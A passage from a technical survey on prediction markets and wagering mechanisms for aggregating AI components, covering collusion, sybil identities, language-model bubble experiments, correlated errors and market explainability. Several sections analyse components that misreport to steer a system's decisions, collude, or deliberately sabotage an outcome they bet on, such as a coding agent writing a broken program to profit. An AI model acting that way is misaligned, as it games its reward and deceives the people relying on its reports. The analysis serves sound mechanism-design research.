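The argument is weaker if the set of traders is fixed. Frozen components can't do more research in response to a larger profit, and no new traders can enter. The existing components can correct the price only with the information and money they already have. Moving the price from 0.9 back to 0.6 risks a loss of 0.41 if it rains. A component with a balance of 0.10 can lower the price only to 0.81.

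Ostrovsky's theorem shows that a fixed group can be enough, but it assumes that every strategic trader cares only about trading profit and never runs out of money. Systems that add new components, such as the Hayek machine and *Economy of Minds*, are closer to Hanson's setting, but a newcomer that can correct the price may take many rounds to appear, and the system acts on the distorted price until then.

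### Collusion and duplicate identities

In some markets, components that coordinate their reports can take money from the others without risk. Suppose the rain forecasters A, B and C, with beliefs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, each wager a third of the total under the weighted-score wagering mechanism. If A and C both report their average, 0.55, instead of their beliefs, the sum of their Brier penalties falls by 0.245 whether or not it rains. Their combined payout rises by 0.027 of the total wagered, and B's falls by the same amount.

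The average forecast is still 0.57, so the agreement does no immediate harm. But if wealth determines future weights, A and C gain influence without becoming more accurate. The system also can't learn from that round which of them forecasts better.

Sharing information can be harmless or even useful in an LMSR. In the coin game, Alice and Bob together earn 0.56 on average, however they divide it. If they share the profit and tell each other what they saw, they have no reason to bluff, and the first trade can move the price to the correct value. A coalition can still bluff against outsiders, just as a single trader can.

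A component gains nothing directly by splitting into several in an LMSR, because moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 earns the same total whether one component does it or ten do. Two Kelly bettors with the same belief and half the wealth each also bet the same total as one bettor with all the wealth. Splitting helps when the rules give something to every component, such as an equal starting weight in Hedge, an allowance in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, or starting capital for newcomers.

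A component can also use extra names to make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose a component with the 80% test raises the price from 0.5 to 0.8, then uses a second name to raise it to 0.94, as if another test had agreed. Bob adds the result of his own test, and the component corrects the price at the end. The second trade costs the component 0.115 on average and the correction earns back 0.096, so the trick loses about 0.02. A component might accept that loss if it has even a small outside interest in a high price.

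The cloned Vickrey society has the opposite problem, because its copies must compete. If one owner controlled both copies of the writer, it could have one bid 0. The other would then pay only the next-highest bid, say 6 for a turn worth 10, and the component that acted before it could receive too little credit.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

In an LMSR, the outcome eventually determines what every contract is worth. If components are paid according to later prices instead, they do best by predicting one another. A bucket brigade partly works this way, since most components earn only the next component's bid.

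Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a market of this kind, which economists had earlier used with people. Six agents forecast the next price of an asset for 50 rounds. An agent earned up to 1,300 points per round for accuracy and nothing if its error was more than 7. The agents' own forecasts set the price:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{average forecast}+3}{1.05}$$

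Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. These figures make the asset worth 60. If all the agents forecast 60, the price is 60, but if they all forecast 500, it is 479. In theory, the agents could all get perfect scores for their forecasts while the price moved away from the asset's worth, with the gap growing by 5% every round until the forecasts reached the experiment's limit.

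When all six agents used the same model, four of the 15 models always produced a bubble, defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. A fifth model did so in 40% of runs. With three models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, prices stayed at or very near 60. Saxena and colleagues then ran 50 markets with six different models, only two of which had produced bubbles in the single-model markets. Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50.

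An agent that knows the asset's true value can't ignore the others, because it earns nothing when the price is far from its forecast. Saxena and colleagues studied this by placing one Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five agents that used Qwen3-14B, a model that forms bubbles. The Gemini and GPT agents both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend.

| Sixth agent | Its average points per round | Average for the Qwen agents | Rounds for a bubble to form | Rounds for the price to halve after the peak |
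|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

In its written reasoning, Gemini predicted what the other agents would forecast and then based its own forecast on that. It earned more than they did, but bubbles formed and burst faster than in a market of six Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and dampened the swings.

The results show that language models can speculate on one another's forecasts when given only instructions, without any training on the payoffs. The results don't show that Gemini deliberately pushed the price to mislead the others. Gemini may also have recognized the experiment, because its reasoning sometimes referred to the price formula, which wasn't in its instructions. The Hayek machine's programs, which learned to exploit bugs, are closer to an example of learned manipulation.

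### Steering the decision

If a system acts on its market's prices, the components' reports can affect which forecasts are ever tested. Suppose a system can try plan X or plan Y, and an LMSR with $b=1$ estimates each plan's chance of success if tried. The system tries the plan with the higher price and cancels all trades on the other. One component trades last and has better information than the market:

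| Plan | Current price | Component's belief | Expected profit from an honest correction, if the system tries the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |

If the component reports both beliefs honestly, the system tries X and the component expects to earn 0.03. If it instead lowers the price of X to 0.4 and raises the price of Y to 0.5, the system tries Y and the component expects to earn 0.22, but the chance of success falls from 80% to 50%. The component loses nothing on its false report about X, because the system never observes whether X would have worked.

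The component has no preference between the plans themselves. It steers the system toward Y only because the market's forecast for Y was less accurate, so correcting it earned a higher score. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this because it encourages honesty only in forecasts that are eventually scored.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder proposed a solution in 2011. The system chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and divides the payoffs for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. Suppose it tries the plan with the higher price 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. It then multiplies payoffs on the less likely plan by ten to make up for how rarely they occur, so the component earns the same on average as if the system had tried and scored both plans. Reporting honestly now earns the component 0.25, while the false report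 about X loses 0.09 on average.

This has two drawbacks. First, the system sometimes takes the option it considers worse, which lowers its chance of success in the example from 80% to 77%. Second, rare payoffs become very large. An LMSR with two outcomes that opens at 0.5 can normally lose at most 0.69, but a 10% chance of trying the other plan raises this limit to 6.9. With a 1% chance, the system loses almost nothing from experimenting, but the limit rises to 69.

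Nobody has to fund those payments when the money is simulated, but a component with a small balance may not be able to cover a loss multiplied by 100, and such rare, large payoffs make the training signal noisy. The method is also unsuitable if one of the options is too dangerous to try even occasionally.

Random choice doesn't help if a component can change the outcome after trading on it. Suppose a coding agent can bet on whether its own program will pass a test, and the price of "pass" is 0.9. The agent earns 0.11 if it writes a working program and moves the price to 1, but 2.30 if it deliberately writes a broken one and moves the price to 0.

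*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyzes a related game in which two people can trade on an outcome and then influence it by voting. If the second person is unlikely to trade, the first predicts that person's vote, and the price reflects the expected outcome. If the second person is likely to trade, the two collude through a price, set by the first, that lets both profit but no longer reflects the expected outcome. A designer can reduce this risk by barring components from trading on results they control, but those components may know the most about them.

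## Does a market protect the result from bad or similar components?

A regret bound guarantees some protection against bad components. In a Kelly market with 1,000 components that start with equal wealth, the bound of Beygelzimer and colleagues still holds if 999 of the components are broken, malicious or working together. One good component is enough for the market to predict well, and nobody has to know in advance which one it is.

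Suppose one component always gives a probability of 0.9 to the outcome that occurs, and the other 999 give it 0.1. A plain average gives that outcome about 0.1 in every round. The Kelly market also starts at about 0.1, but each round multiplies the good component's wealth by nine relative to each rival's. That component's share of the total wealth rises from 0.1% to 42% after three rounds and 87% after four.

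Regret compares the system with its best component, so low regret doesn't help if all the components fail on the same questions. A regret bound also limits only the total loss, and most of that loss can fall in a single important round. The comparison uses the reports that the best component actually made, so if another component's bluff misleads that component, regret can stay low while the forecasts get worse.

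### One failure by a trusted component

Suppose a component holds 99% of the wealth and gives a probability of 0.01 to what then happens, while all the others give it 0.9. The market price is

$$0.99\times0.01+0.01\times0.9\approx0.019$$

If the event was "this command will delete the customer database", a system that accepts risks below 5% would have run the command. The failed component loses almost half its wealth only after the command has run, and it still holds about 52% of the total. If the same thing happens again, the price is 0.43 and the component's share falls to about 1%.

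This outcome is consistent with the regret bound. From that round on, the market's loss can exceed the others' by at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, because they started with only 1% of the money. The actual difference was 3.9.

A component can reach a 99% share of the money without an outstanding record. If it starts with half the money and assigns a probability of 0.9 to each actual outcome, while its only rival assigns 0.8, it reaches 99% after 39 rounds. Those rounds could all be routine questions, and the critical question may be of a kind the component has never faced. Wagers that vary by question, as in WALLA, help only if the component can detect that it is unreliable on that question.

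A designer could cap every component's influence at 50%, which would raise the price in the example from 0.019 to 0.455. But the cap also lowers the price of the correct outcome when the trusted component is the only one that is right. If that component gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.99 and the others give it 0.1, the price is 0.55 with the cap and 0.98 without it.

### Redistributing wealth

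A related problem arises when the best component changes over time. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that Bayesian averaging, which a Kelly market reproduces, never does better than the best single expert over the whole period. If the two components in the last example swapped accuracies after 39 rounds, the one that is now better would need another 39 rounds just to match the other's wealth.

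The standard remedy is *Fixed Share*, an algorithm by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth. After each round, it takes a fraction $\alpha$ of every component's wealth and divides the proceeds equally among all $k$ components:

$$w_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,w_i+\frac{\alpha}{k}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and the same two components, the leader's share levels off at about 82% instead of approaching 100%. If the leader then fails as before, the price is 0.17 instead of 0.019, and the leader's share drops to 7% after redistribution.

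Redistribution makes the forecast slightly worse in ordinary rounds, because the weaker component keeps 18% of the wealth. The market prices the actual outcome at 0.88 instead of almost 0.90, which adds about 0.02 to the logarithmic loss per round. The reduction in loss at the failure offsets about 110 such rounds, so redistribution at this rate is worthwhile if such failures are more frequent than that, or if a single one does unusual harm.

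Koolen and de Rooij also give a regret bound against a sequence of experts. If the sequence divides $t$ rounds into $m$ periods and follows one expert in each, the regret is at most

$$m\ln k+(t-1)\big[-\alpha^*\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha^*)\ln(1-\alpha)\big]$$

where $\alpha^*=(m-1)/(t-1)$ is how often the sequence actually switches. For ten experts, 1,000 rounds and five periods, the best setting is $\alpha\approx0.004$:

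| Redistribution rate $\alpha$ | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 48.5 |
| 0.004 | 37.6 |
| 0.05 | 74.5 |

If one expert is best throughout, redistributing at a rate of 0.004 raises the bound from 2.3 to 6.3. The designer has to choose the rate $\alpha$ before seeing the data, and the penalty for a wrong choice grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) argues that no fixed rate will suit both stable and changing conditions. It also argues against redistributing equally among experts, since past losses may show which ones are likely to do well next.

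In an open system, equal handouts also reward an attacker for registering many identities, as starting capital for newcomers does.

### Limiting the influence of newcomers

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, address this attack on sites that recommend books or films. Their *influence limiter* is an earlier relative of Kutty and Sami's reputation algorithm, and for each person who receives recommendations it works as follows:

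1. Raters report one after another, and each report can change the predicted rating of an item.
2. If the person later rates the item, the algorithm measures whether each rater's change made the prediction more or less accurate.
3. It adds the improvement to the rater's record, or subtracts the damage.
4. It scales down the rater's next change so that the largest possible damage is no more than the rater's record plus a small allowance, $c/n$.

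An attacker with up to $n$ identities can therefore do at most $c$ net damage over all items. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many raters are honest. A rater that wants the most influence also does best by rating honestly.

As in Kutty and Sami's algorithm, this protection wastes information from honest newcomers. Suppose a new rater can use a share of its full influence equal to its record plus the allowance, and that each report at full influence would improve the prediction by 0.5. That share then grows by half with every report. With an allowance of 0.01, the rater reaches full influence after 12 reports. Reducing the allowance to 0.0001 protects against 100 times as many identities but only about doubles the wait, to 23 reports.

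In general, the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of $n/c$. Resnick and Sami prove that any algorithm with the same protection must lose about as much in the worst case. A system therefore can't protect against an unlimited number of identities unless it ignores every rater. A designer who creates all the components doesn't have this problem, and can give new ones more influence from the start.

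The limiter doesn't prevent a trusted component from failing. Resnick and Sami limit net damage over time, so a rater with a long record of useful reports can do a lot of harm with one bad report. An attacker could build up such a record on purpose. The limiter also counts only the immediate change in the prediction, not a misleading report's effect on later raters.

### When components fail together

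If all the components assign probability 0.01 to the outcome that occurs, the market price of that outcome is 0.01, however the wealth is divided among them. Averaging helps only to the extent that the components make different errors.

To measure this, suppose that $N$ forecasters have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

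$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

Independent forecasters would achieve the same variance with a smaller group, whose size is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

This is the *effective number* of forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. The effective number stays below $1/\rho$ however large $N$ becomes. With a correlation of 0.7, a thousand forecasters are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for panels of language models that judge other models' answers.

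Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Weights learned from past results could bring the system close to 90.5%, because a regret bound limits how far it can fall behind the best single model. But those weights can't identify which model is right when the models that usually do best are wrong.

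In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters that both knew the true probability would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same chance outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. The models were fairly old by 2026, but newer ones may be no more diverse. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 studies which found that more capable models have more strongly correlated errors.

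### Ten agents from one model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect in an actual market. Ten agents, all using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, traded in an LMSR on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the agents traded in random order for three rounds per question. Each agent started with 100 dollars and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions. An agent bet only if its stated confidence was higher than the price of its answer, and it staked a larger share of its wealth when the gap was larger.

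The correlation between two honest agents' errors was 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. They tended to be all right or all wrong. Adding agents didn't help:

| Number of agents | Accuracy | Effective number, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

Begin and colleagues say that the ten-agent market did worse than a single agent, but the difference is within the margin of error. The safer conclusion is that the market brought no measurable benefit.

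They attribute much of the correlation to *preference training*, which adjusts a model toward the answers that people or other models prefer. To test this, they compared versions of the same model before and after one common form of it, direct preference optimization:

| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
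| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton result is the weakest evidence, because a model barely better than guessing makes fairly random errors. The Tulu results are more convincing. A further training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation only slightly, to 0.83.

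Preference training may still be worthwhile. It made each agent from the larger Tulu model about ten percentage points more accurate, and Begin and colleagues don't report whether a market of the less correlated agents would have done better. TruthfulQA may also produce unusually high correlations, because its wrong answers are misconceptions that many models learn from their training text.

Making the model's output more random also lowers the correlation. At the most random setting tested, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 61.9%. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 70.4% for identical agents, a difference within the margin of error.

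Mixing models reduced the correlation most. Agents from different model families had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for agents from the same model. Begin and colleagues calculate that this raises the effective number of independent forecasters among ten agents from 1.4 to 2.2. That calculation applies 0.40 to every pair, as if all ten agents came from different families. With five Llama agents and five from another family, Qwen2.5, many pairs still share a model, and the formula gives about 1.9. Even an unlimited number of model families with a correlation of 0.40 would raise the effective number only to 2.5.

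### Malicious agents in markets and debates

Begin and colleagues then told some of the agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. For comparison, they had the agents debate. Each agent gave an answer with reasons, read the others' arguments and answered again. The malicious agents argued for the answer they believed to be wrong.

| Honest agents | Malicious agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
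|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, but worse when most were malicious. Debating agents see each other's arguments, which can spread a correct answer through a mostly honest group but can spread a wrong one just as well, while agents in the market see only prices.

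With nine malicious agents, the market scores 59.6%, well below the 70.2% that one honest agent scores alone. A designer who knew which agent was honest would do better without a market. The malicious agents also seem to have followed their instructions poorly. If they had always bet against the answer that an honest agent would choose, their errors would have had a correlation of about −0.70 with the honest agents' errors, but the actual correlation was −0.33. It is therefore unclear how much of the market's resistance came from prices and wealth, and how much from the malicious agents' failure to follow instructions. Begin and colleagues didn't test a plain majority vote, which would have helped to separate the two.

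The market was much more accurate when an extra rule made the malicious agents skip a bet if the price of the right answer was already above 0.65. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine malicious agents, and from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight. The malicious agents skipped a little under half of their bets.

The experiment's software blocked these bets, using the correct answer to decide when, so the agents didn't choose to skip them. Begin and colleagues call the lack of such bets "self-deterrence" because, they say, overturning a confident market takes too much money. But each agent starts with 100 dollars, and moving the right answer's price from 0.9 down to 0.5 costs only 59.

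The rule probably also gave the market information about the correct answer, because it removed malicious bets only when the market was right. When the market was wrong, the malicious agents often shared the honest agents' misconception, so their bets against their own beliefs pushed the price toward the correct answer. This could explain how the market beat a single honest agent. A real attacker would have no reason to follow such a rule, so the results without it are a better guide to how the market would handle one.

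### Do language-model traders reach the right price?

The Kelly guarantee assumes that the market finds the price at which the bets balance. A program can calculate that price directly, but language models trading freely may never reach it.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. The experiment used a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade occurs when two offers meet. Each of 11 buyers had a private maximum price and each of 11 sellers a private minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. Supply and demand balanced at $2.00, with six trades per round. No trader knew this, but Smith's human traders came close to it within five rounds.

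The table gives the results for three language models, averaged over ten runs. Price spread is the typical distance of trade prices from two dollars, as a percentage of two dollars. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 0.72 |
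| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 0.91 |
| Smith's human traders | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | not given |

None of the models fully converged, and the smallest one came closest. Agents usually improved on the best offer by a single cent, to keep as much profit as possible. GPT-5.4 agents mostly refused to trade until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, and the round often ended before that happened. Each round allowed up to 300 turns, so a higher limit might have led to more trades. The human figures come from a single series of trades and may not be typical.

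An automated market maker avoids the waiting, but traders still have to work out what earlier trades reveal. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested this in 1,772 LMSR markets, each with three language-model traders. Three yes-or-no facts determined the answer to each question, and each trader knew only some of them. Ostrovsky's theorem applies to all the questions, so with perfectly rational traders and enough time, the price should have reached the truth.

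In one version, each trader knew one of the three facts, and the answer was "yes" only if all three were true. When they are all true, the first trader should move the price to 0.25. The second can infer from this that the first fact is true, and should move the price to 0.5. The third should then move it to 1. The median market's final price for the right answer was only 0.73, compared with almost 1 in two easier versions.

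In the hardest version, each trader knew two of the three facts, and the answer was "yes" only if exactly two were true. All three were true, so the first two traders should have left the price at 0.5. The third trader then had to infer the answer from the unchanged price, because the second would have moved it to 1 if the fact the third trader didn't know had been false. The median final price was 0.5, no better than a guess. In more than 19% of these markets, the price of the right answer ended at practically zero.

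More rounds of trading didn't improve accuracy, and neither did public comments, because the agents mostly kept their information to themselves. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, where they more often left the price near 0.5 instead of pushing it to the wrong extreme. Later models may solve the hardest version too. A designer who controls all the components could also avoid the problem by giving the three facts to one model.

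## Can prices, trades and wealth explain a prediction?

A market leaves a record of how it reached its price, even when that price is wrong. The price is the system's forecast, the trades show which components moved it, and the balances show which components have made money so far. People who recommend markets as a readable form of machine learning usually have this record in mind.

The price alone explains little. A Kelly market whose three components have equal wealth gives rain a price of 0.57 whether all three assign it a probability of 0.57 or they assign 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Someone deciding whether to rely on the forecast would want to know whether the components agreed, and only the trades show that.

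### Dividing the credit for a price

In a market scoring rule, the traders' payoffs add up to the closing score minus the opening score, but each trader's share depends on who traded first. A payoff is therefore not a reliable measure of how much that component contributed to the forecast.

Suppose an LMSR with $b=1$ opens at 0.5, and two components read the same radar image, which justifies a 0.7 chance of rain. The first to trade moves the price to 0.7 and earns $\ln(0.7/0.5)=0.34$ if it rains. The other agrees with the new price, so it doesn't trade and earns nothing. If they trade in the opposite order, the other component gets the credit, although both have the same information as before.

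Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, compares several ways to pay for information, using an example with these probabilities and a third participant. Here the third component reads a barometer, which also justifies 0.7 on its own. The radar image and the barometer together justify 0.9. If it rains, the payments are:

| Payment rule | Radar 1 | Radar 2 | Barometer | Total |
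|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each component alone | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Market, radar components first | 0.34 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Market, barometer first, then radar 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Leave one out | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is the average of what a component would earn over all possible orderings of the components. It gives the two radar components equal credit, and the values of all the components still add up to the full improvement. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that calculating it exactly takes a number of evaluations that grows like $2^n$ for $n$ participants. For 20 components, that means evaluating about a million versions of the market, so researchers use approximations.

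The leave-one-out rule credits a component with the difference between the score using all components' information and the score without that component's. It needs only one extra calculation per component, but it can mislead a designer who uses it to decide what to delete. Both radar components receive zero credit because each makes the other redundant, yet deleting both would lower the forecast from 0.9 to 0.7.

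The rule makes the opposite error when pieces of information are useful only together. For example, two components might each reveal one coin when the question is whether the coins match. If they match, the second component to report gets the whole gain of 0.69. The Shapley value gives each component 0.35, while leave-one-out gives each 0.69, for a total of twice the actual improvement.

The Shapley value depends on how one defines the worth of a group, so averaging over orders doesn't settle what a fair division is. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) designs payments to publishers whose work goes into AI answers. It proves that the Shapley value gives an equal split under one definition of worth and pays only the first publisher under another, which counts how much of the answer the group published first.

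If a designer can rerun the market, a simpler option is to remove a component and see how the price changes. With frozen betting functions, one rerun measures that change exactly. Language-model traders may respond to the altered prices differently each time, so the designer would need more than one rerun.

Payoffs also depend on the outcome. If the radar components trade first and it stays dry, the barometer component loses 1.10 for moving the price from 0.7 to 0.9, even though its evidence justified the move. Judging its skill takes many rounds, and wealth is supposed to summarize those rounds.

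### Wealth as a record of performance

Under Kelly betting, a component's share of the wealth can be read as the posterior probability that its model is correct, but only relative to the other models in the pool. Suppose 1,024 components each bet everything on a different sequence of ten coin flips. After ten flips, one component has all the money, though none of them can forecast coin flips. Bayes' rule correctly gives its model a posterior probability of 1, but only on the assumption that one of the 1,024 models is right.

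The effect of luck on wealth also fades slowly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6 in every round, one component always reports 0.6, and the only other component always reports 0.5. The worse forecaster is richer 37% of the time after ten rounds, and still 18% of the time after 100. The wealth shares do reflect how weak the evidence is, though. If the event occurs in five of the first ten rounds, the worse forecaster holds only 55% of the money.

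Once a component chooses its own stakes, its wealth is no longer a posterior probability. If a component correctly gives an event a probability of 0.6 each round while the price stays at 0.5, full Kelly betting typically multiplies its wealth by 7.5 over 100 rounds, while half-Kelly betting with the same forecasts multiplies it by 4.5. Rivals affect wealth even more. The wealth of a component that correctly believes 0.8 grows by about 21% per round in the long run if the price is 0.5, but by only about 0.1% if a good rival has already moved the price to 0.78.

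A large balance can therefore mean that a component forecasts well, that it bets heavily, or that no other component bet on its subject. In auctions, other factors can also affect the balance. In *Economy of Minds*, for example, an agent's balance also depends on rent and on which agents entered the bidding after it. It is better to judge a component's accuracy by scoring its past forecasts directly.

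### Markets that assess published research

The most developed attempt to use a market as an explanation comes from a group that predicts whether published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets*, describe the agents, which are simple formulas rather than language models:

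1. The program creates an agent for each past case in the training data. In this application, a case is a paper that researchers have already tried to replicate, described by 41 features such as its p-values, sample size and number of authors.
2. An agent buys only one kind of contract, "will replicate" or "will not replicate", depending on what happened to its own paper.
3. When a new paper arrives, the agent values its contract more highly the more closely the new paper's features match those of its own.
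4. It buys one contract at a time from an LMSR, as long as it has money and its valuation exceeds the cost.

An agent's valuation is

$$\sigma\Big(\alpha\Big[1-\sum_j\theta_j(x_j-h_j)^2\Big]+w\,(p_t-p_0)+\theta_0\Big)$$

where $x_j$ and $h_j$ are feature $j$ of the new paper and of the agent's own paper, and $\theta_j$ is how much that feature counts. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The term with $w$ makes the agent respond to how far its contract's price $p_t$ has moved from the opening price $p_0$. An evolutionary algorithm sets the parameters, keeping profitable agents and deleting the others.

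If no agent finds the new paper similar enough, nobody trades and the market produces no prediction. Nakshatri and colleagues show that if a new paper lies near the boundary between two agents' regions and the agents have unlimited money, the price can swing back and forth forever. The forecast then depends on when the program stops the market.

A prediction market's accuracy is hard to interpret when its agents don't trade on some papers. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (2021) presents its market as an explainable way to judge research. The market was 89.4% accurate, but Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, point out that this figure covers only the roughly one-third of papers on which agents traded. Flipping a coin for the rest would bring overall accuracy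 to about 63%. Human prediction markets correctly predicted 73% of 104 replications, according to *Replication Markets* (2020), although those were partly different studies.

Chakravorti and colleagues tried 441 combinations of settings on the same 192 findings. The best one reached 79% accuracy and produced predictions for 36% of the test papers. They interpret the abstentions as agents that "know what they don't know". Their results on a heart disease dataset weaken this interpretation, because the market with the best settings made a prediction for all but one case and was right only 66% of the time, while standard methods reach 86% or more. Agents trade when a new case resembles an old one, but similar cases can have different outcomes.

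They also added outside agents that knew the right answer and always bet against it. With one such agent per thousand, the market's F1 score, a measure of classification quality that is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from between 0.65 and 0.84 to below 0.35 in all ten versions tested. One agent that always bet on the right answer raised the score to between 0.88 and 0.94. A single outsider probably has this much effect because the trained agents abstain on most papers, which leaves the outsider to set the price. Someone reading the trade record could see that one agent had set the price, but couldn't tell whether it had bet for or against the right answer until the replication results came in.

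### People and agents in the same market

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, published in 2026, describes experiments from April 2023 that added people to these markets. Agents trained on 402 earlier replications traded on 30 new claims from six fields, both alone and alongside researchers from each field.

Every claim received a price this time, but the agents' prices contained almost no information about which claims would replicate. All 30 prices lay between 0.61 and 0.76, so the agents alone predicted that every claim would replicate, and 17 did. The average price was 0.67 for the claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that failed. When people traded alongside the agents, the closing price was on the right side of 0.5 for 16 claims. The mixed markets did have a lower average error in four of the six fields, as the study emphasizes, but the gains are small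 and each field had only five claims. Fifteen of the claims were also traded in a market without agents, where the closing price was on the right side of 0.5 for nine. For the same 15 claims, the agents alone got eight right and the mixed market seven.

Each agent in this experiment started with 500 dollars and each person with 25 dollars per claim, so the starting balances don't reflect past performance. The designers tuned the liquidity to balance the two groups' influence, and they chose settings partly because the pattern of agent participation looked realistic. If the agents seem to divide up the papers sensibly in the trade record, that is partly because the designers selected for it.

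People's trades were even harder to interpret, because different people could make the same purchase for different reasons. In a survey afterward, most said they had traded on their own beliefs about the claim. Others said they had followed the price trend, sold as soon as they were in profit, or had no clear strategy.

Each agent stands for one past paper, so the list of buyers shows a user which past papers are similar and what happened to them. This explains the prediction, and the explanation is useful if the features are sensible. However, a program that looked up the most similar past papers could give the same explanation without a market.

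In *Perspectives from India*, Chakravorti, Koneru and colleagues (2023) showed the tool to 19 researchers at Indian universities. Its interface displays the features, the contracts bought and the price over time. The researchers liked the idea, but two asked for a short, plain-language reason next to the score, and one wanted to know how the tool calculated it. All but three said they would trust a system more if it combined AI with human judgment. In *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search*, Wu, Chakravorti and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 researchers about the same tool. Lack of explainability was again a concern, and participants tended to confuse replicability with generalizability. Both studies collected opinions about a demonstration, and neither measured whether the trade record helped anyone understand a prediction.

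### What a chosen component computes

If the credit problem were solved, an observer would know exactly which component should be paid, but not what that component does. Mixture-of-experts models offer the best evidence on this, because the router's choice of subnetworks is fully visible.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each subnetwork has a single subject. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many narrow features that people can often name. For each subnetwork, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it and grouped them by meaning. All 20 would fall into one group if the subnetwork had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if features were assigned at random. The averages were 10.8 groups for one model and 11.3 for another. For example, one subnetwork handled both instructions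 to a C compiler and "spices and herbs".

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested directly. Unrelated subjects rarely appear together, so they can share a subnetwork with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute, because when a batch of text covers only a few subjects and every subnetwork must receive an equal share of it, the router has to split up tokens that belong together. If load balancing does contribute, the congestion prices that keep these models efficient also make their subnetworks harder to describe.

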